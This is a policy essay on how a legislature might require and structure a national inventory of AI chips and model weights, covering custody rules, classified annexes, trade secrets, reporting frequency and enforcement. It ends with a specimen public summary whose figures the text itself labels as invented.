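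Governments account for keys and pathogens by naming a person responsible for the material, listing who may handle it, and recording who did. Reports from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) count decisions about software flaws but don't cover who can open the files that contain the exploits. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lost control of such files in 2016, when someone copied a large collection of its hacking tools. The agency learned of this a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. An internal review found that the system had no user monitoring. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

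### Where custody and access records fail

The most damaging thief may be someone with authorised access. John Walker, an American naval officer, and the ring he ran sold key lists to the Soviet Union from 1967 until his arrest in 1985. For part of that time he was the custodian of his ship's keys. He photographed the lists and put them back, so none were missing at the next inventory. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He was responsible for the flask that investigators identified as the source of the anthrax. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had claimed.

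Two-person handling makes this kind of theft harder because the thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. A developer could apply the same rule to weights by having its software refuse to export the complete files until a second person approves. Walker needed only a small camera to copy keys, but the 16-bit version of Heron is about 66 billion times the size of a 256-bit key, so a monitoring system has a much better chance of noticing the copying.

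Inventories can also miss working copies. The pathogen rules require an inventory of living agents in long-term storage, so a culture that scientists are using this week may not appear in it. Heron's 2,500 copies in chip memory are similar, and listing either would be pointless. But someone has to decide when a working copy becomes a stored one. In biology this is fairly clear, because stored cultures go into a freezer. For weights, a sensible rule would be that any copy still on a disk after a fixed period, perhaps seven days, goes into the custodian's register.

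All these systems also depend on holders coming forward. The government can control who makes the keys for its own networks, but pathogens turn up in patients, and anyone might find a software flaw. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, an unregistered laboratory that identifies a listed agent must notify the programme and then either register to keep it, transfer it to a registered laboratory, or destroy it. An inventory law could offer the same choice to an engineer who finds an old checkpoint on a laptop. It should protect people who report promptly, since an engineer who expects to lose their job will probably delete the file and say nothing, and the custodian will never learn where else it had been.

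The lack of a remedy for a stolen model is harder to fix. But if a thief takes Heron Cyber, the developer still has its own copy and can use it to look for flaws in important software before the thief does. Vendors could then fix some of the flaws the stolen model would have found. To prepare, custodians could name in each entry the vendors and agencies they would warn first. This would help much less if the stolen model's main danger were biological, because vaccines take far longer to prepare than software fixes.

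## Who receives the report, how often, and with what kept secret

A report listing Heron's five sites and their security levels would help a committee protect the model, but it would also help a thief choose where to break in. A legislature therefore has to decide who may read each part of the inventory and how soon after the count.

### Three ways to deliver it

The agency could publish a summary and send Congress nothing else. Every member could then quote the figures in debate, and outside researchers could compare the totals with their own estimates. But a summary that is safe to publish can't name a badly protected site, so a committee might learn that one exists and have no way to ask about it.

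A confidential report to committees can name the site. Congress receives the yearly nuclear assessment in this form. But few people read such a report, and those who do can't show it to an outside expert or cite it in an open hearing. A member who wanted more money to protect weights would have to ask colleagues to take the reasons on trust.

The third design is a public summary with a classified annex. The research-security section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill comes close to it. The Secretary of Defense would submit an unclassified report and could add a classified annex. The Secretary would have to post certain lists on a searchable public website, but the main report would only have to go to the defence committees, so it could be unclassified without being public. An inventory law should therefore require the agency to publish the summary by a set date.

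A public summary with a nonpublic annex suits an AI inventory best, although officials could use the annex to hide embarrassing figures. The law can limit this by listing the fields that must be public. It can also require that GAO receive both parts, so that auditors can confirm that the published totals match the annex.

Classified clusters need their own reporting rule. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's baseline inventory of its AI activities left out classified activities. An AI inventory with the same gap could miss nearly everything AI Arsenal buys. A single rounded total for classified clusters would reveal little and close most of the gap.

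The annex should go to the armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees of both chambers. The commerce committees would need the pages on private companies.

### Which field goes where

Some records should not go to Congress. A committee has no use for a list of 100,000 serial numbers, and every extra copy has to be protected. The agency or the custodian can keep such records and show them to auditors.

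| Field | Public summary | Classified annex | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by model and status | National totals | Each large cluster | Totals show growth; one cluster's orders show a company's plans |
| Capacity, memory and network speed | National capacity; number of clusters able to train a frontier model | Each large cluster | Readers can follow the trend without learning who could train what |
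| Power | Totals by grid region | Each site | Grid planners work by region |
| Site | Number of sites | Addresses of government clusters and of sites with hazardous models | An attacker needs the address |
| Owner and operator | Names of large custodians | What each one holds | Outsiders may notice a company missing from the list |
| Tenants | Shares by type of customer | Names, for large clusters | Contracts are often trade secrets |
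| Utilisation | National average | Each government network | Tests claims of redundancy |
| Model versions, parents and training compute | Released models; a count of hazardous ones | Unreleased hazardous models | An unreleased model is a trade secret |
| File hashes | One combined code for the whole inventory | None; the agency keeps them | A thief could use a public hash to prove to a buyer that a stolen file is genuine |
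| People who can copy the weights | National total | Total for each custodian | Names would help a foreign service recruit insiders, so custodians keep them |
| Security level | Number of hazardous models with a copy below the required level | Each site | A weak site is a target |
| Hazard tests | Which thresholds any model has crossed | Results, tools and defences | Details could teach an attacker what works |
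| Stored copies | Number found outside approved sites | Custodian and cause | Custodians keep the full register |
| Disposals and deletions | Totals | Cases under investigation | Totals explain why the stock fell |
| Government requirement and shortfall | Total cost of closing the gap | Each network | An enemy could exploit a known shortage |
| Confidence grade | Every line | Every line | Readers need it wherever they see a figure |

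### A guide for thieves and rivals

An attacker with the annex could go straight to the weakest site. Suppose a model is held at five sites, and an attack has a 1% chance of success at each of four sites and a 20% chance at the fifth. An attacker who picked a site at random would succeed 4.8% of the time, while one with the annex would succeed 20% of the time. A rival government could also use the annex to see which American clusters would matter most in a war.

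Classifying the list doesn't remove this objection, because the agency's computers become a target. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence of data theft, but it warned the plants that the hackers might have seen the files.

Supporters of an inventory can reply that a thief gains nothing from a national total, and that the agency can store the remaining data in separate systems. It could keep addresses in one and security levels in another, under different random identifiers, with the table that links them on a machine with no network connection. Someone who broke into one system would get only the addresses or only the security levels.

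Delaying publication protects some fields. If the agency published chip orders a year late, most of the chips would already be running and a competitor would learn little about the buyer's plans. Delay doesn't protect an address, because the building will still be there. It also makes totals less useful to the public. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has in leading clusters, a six-month-old figure is only 63% of the current one. Committees should receive their reports without the delay.

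Epoch AI's public database already locates many of the sites, and a foreign intelligence service can probably find more, so their locations are less secret than the objection assumes. The more valuable secrets are which sites store a dangerous model and how well their owners protect it. No precaution makes that information harmless, because even if it is split up, someone must be able to combine the parts. A legislature should therefore ask for site-level details only where it expects to use them.

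Aggregate totals can still reveal a single company's capacity. If only two companies run clusters in a region, each can subtract its own capacity from the regional total to learn the other's. Statistical agencies avoid this by withholding any figure that has too few contributors or one dominant contributor. They often withhold a second figure so that readers can't recover the first by subtraction. Since five companies own most of the world's AI capacity, an agency that followed these rules might have to leave much of a regional table blank.

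Totals can also be falsely reassuring. A public summary might show 58 of 60 sites at SL3 or above while the other two store the most dangerous model in the country. The table above therefore counts exposed models instead of compliant sites. Heron would count as exposed because of its one weaker site.

### Trade secrets

A rival that knew how many chips a developer had on order, and when they would start running, could guess when the developer's next model would appear. A supplier could raise prices for a customer it knew was short of capacity. Regularly publishing each company's figures might also make it easier for competitors to coordinate to limit supply, which would hurt their customers.

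American law already protects some of this information. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information from the public, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authorisation. Neither law keeps the information from a congressional committee. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company can't rule out a member reading its figures aloud on the floor.

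On the other hand, companies disclose a lot when it suits them, as OpenAI did with its total power capacity. If they could decide what was secret, they would probably mark every field secret. A better model is the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, under which plants report their releases of toxic chemicals every year and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes each plant's figures. A plant may withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but it must justify the claim, and the public can ask the agency to review it.

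Under a similar rule, a developer could easily justify secrecy for its chip orders and unreleased models, but less easily for the number of chips in a three-year-old cluster. Secrecy claims should also lapse after about two years unless the company renews them, because most plans are public by then.

### Small holders and split holdings

Suppose a full filing costs $20,000 a year in staff time. That is 0.0004% of what the Ohio cluster cost to build, but about 0.6% of what a university department's 64 H100s would cost at the same price per chip. Officials would gain very little from the department's filing, since it would take more than 1,500 such departments to match the Ohio cluster. A high reporting threshold for hardware would therefore leave out little useful information.

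Model weights need a separate test from hardware for inclusion in the inventory. A hundred H100s can run six copies of Heron, so a small company with a hazardous model belongs in the inventory even if it has too little hardware to qualify.

Owners can avoid a threshold by splitting what they hold. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, a company with 19,000 could put 9,500 in each of two subsidiaries. The law can prevent the easiest form of splitting by counting together everything under common control. Congress has dealt with a similar problem in banking, where banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and it is a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. Under that law, however, the tax authority seized money from small businesses that had earned it legally and deposited it in small amounts, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures.

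A gentler remedy is to narrow the gap between what owners must report above and below the threshold. If owners of 2,000 to 10,000 chips had to file the same short entry as owners of older clusters, a company would gain little by splitting. Officials could also see whether suspiciously many owners reported just under 10,000 chips.

### Could a register become a licence?

Some critics would accept a count of chips but fear that once the government knows who has them, it can more easily require permission to use them. Officials might not even need a new law if they could reject a filing or spend six months asking questions about it.

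The history of pathogen rules gives this fear some support. A 1996 law made laboratories register if they transferred certain dangerous agents. In 2002 Congress extended registration to laboratories that merely possessed them and required government approval for each person with access, so registration is now effectively a licence. But the anthrax letters of 2001 came between the two laws, and Congress would probably have acted after them with or without a register. The toxic-release reports show that the change isn't inevitable. Plants have filed them since the late 1980s and have never needed permission as part of the filing.

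A drafter can make it harder for officials to turn a reporting requirement into control over AI training. The law could make a filing effective when the agency receives it, give the agency no power to reject or delay it, and forbid officials to use the inventory statute to stop a training run. Such limits can last, as federal law has barred the government since 1986 from using gun dealers' records to set up a national firearms registry.

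People who favour licensing would object that the agency might discover Heron Cyber on a badly protected server and have no authority to act. This lack of authority is a drawback, but it encourages more candid filings, as do the AI Incident Reporting Act's limits on using reports. Congress could reduce the drawback with a separate law on security standards.

### How often to report

If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, its growth in a quarter is:

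*Growth in a quarter = 2.5^(1/4) − 1 = 26%*

If custodians count their holdings on 31 December and the agency delivers its report on 1 March, capacity will by then be about 17% higher than the reported figure. Just before the next report arrives, it will be 2.9 times that figure.

| | Annual report | Quarterly update | Event notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the figures on arrival | 2 months | 2 months | Days |
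| Age just before the next one | 14 months | 5 months | Does not apply |
| Actual capacity by then | 2.9 times the printed figure | 1.5 times | Does not apply |
| Most useful for | Budgets, audits and hazard tests | Running capacity and chips on order | Thefts, new custodians and planned open releases |
| Main weakness | Soon out of date | More work; one large delivery can look like a trend | Silence may mean that a custodian missed the event |

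An annual report is frequent enough for most budget decisions, as long as it arrives before the committees write their bills. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its defence bill on 15 June, so staff who received an inventory on 1 March would have had three and a half months to use it. Hazard tests and audits are also too expensive to repeat every quarter.

Quarterly figures would help a committee following a purchase such as AI Arsenal. A table of about ten totals would be enough. This should add little work for the custodians if software updates their register when chips arrive or leave, but a lot if someone has to count by hand each quarter.

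Events need their own notices because some can't wait for the end of a quarter. A notice can also come before the event. The research-security section of the Senate bill would require the Secretary to tell the armed services committees at least 15 days before letting a university sign an otherwise forbidden foreign contract. Advance notice would also suit the open release of a hazardous model, because nobody can undo it. Each custodian could confirm every quarter that it has sent all the notices it owed, so that legislators can tell whether a lack of notices means there was nothing to report.

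In the best arrangement, custodians would file quarterly, the agency would pass the totals to committees, and the full report with its annex would follow once a year.

### Late, empty and expired reports

The Pentagon had to send Congress about 500 reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). If all the 2020 reports were yearly, committees would receive about 27 a week. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says officials now use AI tools to write the reports, cutting the work on a report from 200 hours to five.

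Faster drafting could reduce delays in reporting and give officials more time to check figures. But somebody still has to count what the report describes. A language model asked to describe the Department's idle GPUs without access to a register may write a fluent paragraph with no number in it, or make a number up. Faster drafting could also lead to more boilerplate, which the Department had some reason to avoid when it took many hours to write.

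A committee can protect itself by asking for tables with fixed definitions, taken directly from the register, that show the previous year's figures beside the new ones. Missing information is easier to spot in a table than in prose. To write the annex, officials would need a drafting tool on a network cleared for the same secrets.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* acknowledges "modest improvement" in how promptly the administration sends budget details, and adds new reporting requirements to speed up delivery. The committee complains that requests for authority to sign multiyear contracts arrived in a set of corrections, months after the budget itself.

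Expiry dates end reports that no one wants any more, but they can also cut off a series just as it becomes useful. The Senate's research-security section would require yearly reports until the end of 2040 but updated lists only until the end of 2032, so for eight years committees could read about the programme without being sure of getting its current lists. A more serious gap opened in July 2023, when Congress let the law behind the federal chemical-security programme lapse and officials could no longer make plants declare which dangerous chemicals they held. An inventory law could run for ten years, with a GAO review in the ninth so that Congress has to consider renewal before the law expires.

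The work also requires staff. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps military offices follow the Department's AI principles, had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO, which published these findings on 14 October, that they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a reorganisation. GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. A council where offices share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

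The Department has more than 300 AI projects under way, or over 100 for each member of that staff. GAO surveyed officials from ten of them, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate a Department-wide rate, and some were at an early stage. But officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system may also not know who will keep track of its weights.

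The Pentagon agreed to give its Responsible AI Council a charter and address the staffing gap. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering action on two older recommendations, which were to define each organisation's duties when offices collaborate on AI and to put someone in charge of identifying the Department's AI workforce, with a timetable. An inventory law could avoid both problems by naming one responsible official and funding the posts.

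Oversight offices can easily lose expertise. In 2026 GAO reported large cuts in civilian posts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, including the staff who assess individual weapons, and warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing. Congress would also need a few specialists of its own to catch errors in the reports, such as a utilisation figure calculated with the wrong denominator.

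### Withholding travel money

Both chambers' drafts of the 2027 defence act would withhold some of officials' travel money until they meet Congress's demands. The House Armed Services Committee would limit the Defense Secretary's office to 75% of its travel funds until the Secretary certifies that the Department complies with a section of the 2025 act. The committee also adopted two amendments that would limit travel for the offices of the Defense and Navy secretaries until they brief it on a sea-launched nuclear missile, according to Defense Daily's *HASC NDAA Would Limit Travel Funds Until SecDef, SecNav Provide Update*.

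Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* reports that senators want investigations and unedited video of strikes on boats. A related amendment that would have tied the travel money to a report on how the Iran war had affected readiness failed by one vote. Liccardo's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a much tighter limit of 25% until the armed services committees receive unredacted investigations of civilian harm.

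The Senate bill also has two sections limiting travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon's AI office is now part of that under secretary's organization, so the limits could also put pressure on the people who would compile an inventory.

Travel limits are attractive because they annoy senior officials without harming the forces, but a thin report can release the money just as a good one can. Requiring certification by the Secretary helps somewhat, but then the Secretary judges the Department's own compliance. A better condition for an inventory would be a short statement from GAO that every required field has either a figure or a reason for its absence.

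Congress can also withhold part of a programme's own budget. Sections of the Senate bill do this until Congress receives reports on a new airborne command post and on software buying. If Congress funded AI Arsenal in full but withheld a quarter until it received a baseline count, it would hold back about $7.4 billion. That would put pressure on the Department to report, but it could also delay chips that some networks need, so it is better to start by withholding travel money. Neither method works on private companies, which would need to face fines instead.

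Congress had not passed the 2027 act by early December 2026. In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the prospects of both uncertain. It also reported that Democrats, who were about to take control of both chambers, had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Demands for reports are therefore likely to grow whether or not these provisions pass.

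### A specimen summary

This is what the public page might look like in the second year of an American inventory. All its figures are invented.

**National AI inventory: public summary, year 2**

*Count date: 31 December. Published: 1 March. Letters grade accuracy and numbers grade completeness; A1 is best.*

| Stock | Last year | This year | Change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running accelerators | 12.0 million | 17.5 million | +46% | A1 |
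| Running capacity, in H100-equivalents | 24 million | 54 million | +125% | A1 |
| Accelerators in storage or awaiting power | 1.0 million | 1.4 million | +40% | A1 |
| Sites | 410 | 468 | +14% | A2 |
| Share of running accelerators in use | 86% | 83% | −3 points | B2 |
| Share of peak that busy accelerators reach | 38% | 41% | +3 points | B2 |
| Classified government capacity, in H100-equivalents (rounded; included above) | 300,000 | 500,000 | +67% | C3 |
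| Models above a hazard threshold | 21 | 34 | +13 | A2 |
| Those with a copy below the required security level | 6 | 4 | −2 | B3 |
| People who can copy those models' files | 1,900 | 1,400 | −26% | A3 |
| Copies found outside approved sites | 17 | 9 | −8 | B3 |

| Unexplained difference | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Held last year | 13.0 million |
| Delivered | + 7.4 million |
| Exported | − 0.8 million |
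| Retired | − 0.5 million |
| Expected this year | 19.1 million |
| Declared this year | 18.9 million |
| Difference | 200,000 (1%) |
| Since traced to shipments in transit | 120,000 |
| Still unexplained | 80,000 |

*Notes*

- At this year's average, the 80,000 unexplained accelerators would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The agency has asked manufacturers for the delivery records and will give the result in its next quarterly update.
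- Custodians searched 61,000 machines for stray copies, up from 22,000 last year.
- The agency closed 31 cluster entries. Owners scrapped 19 of the clusters and exported seven, and five fell below the minimum size.
- Two custodians filed late, and the agency fined both.
- No independent auditor has yet visited the classified government clusters.
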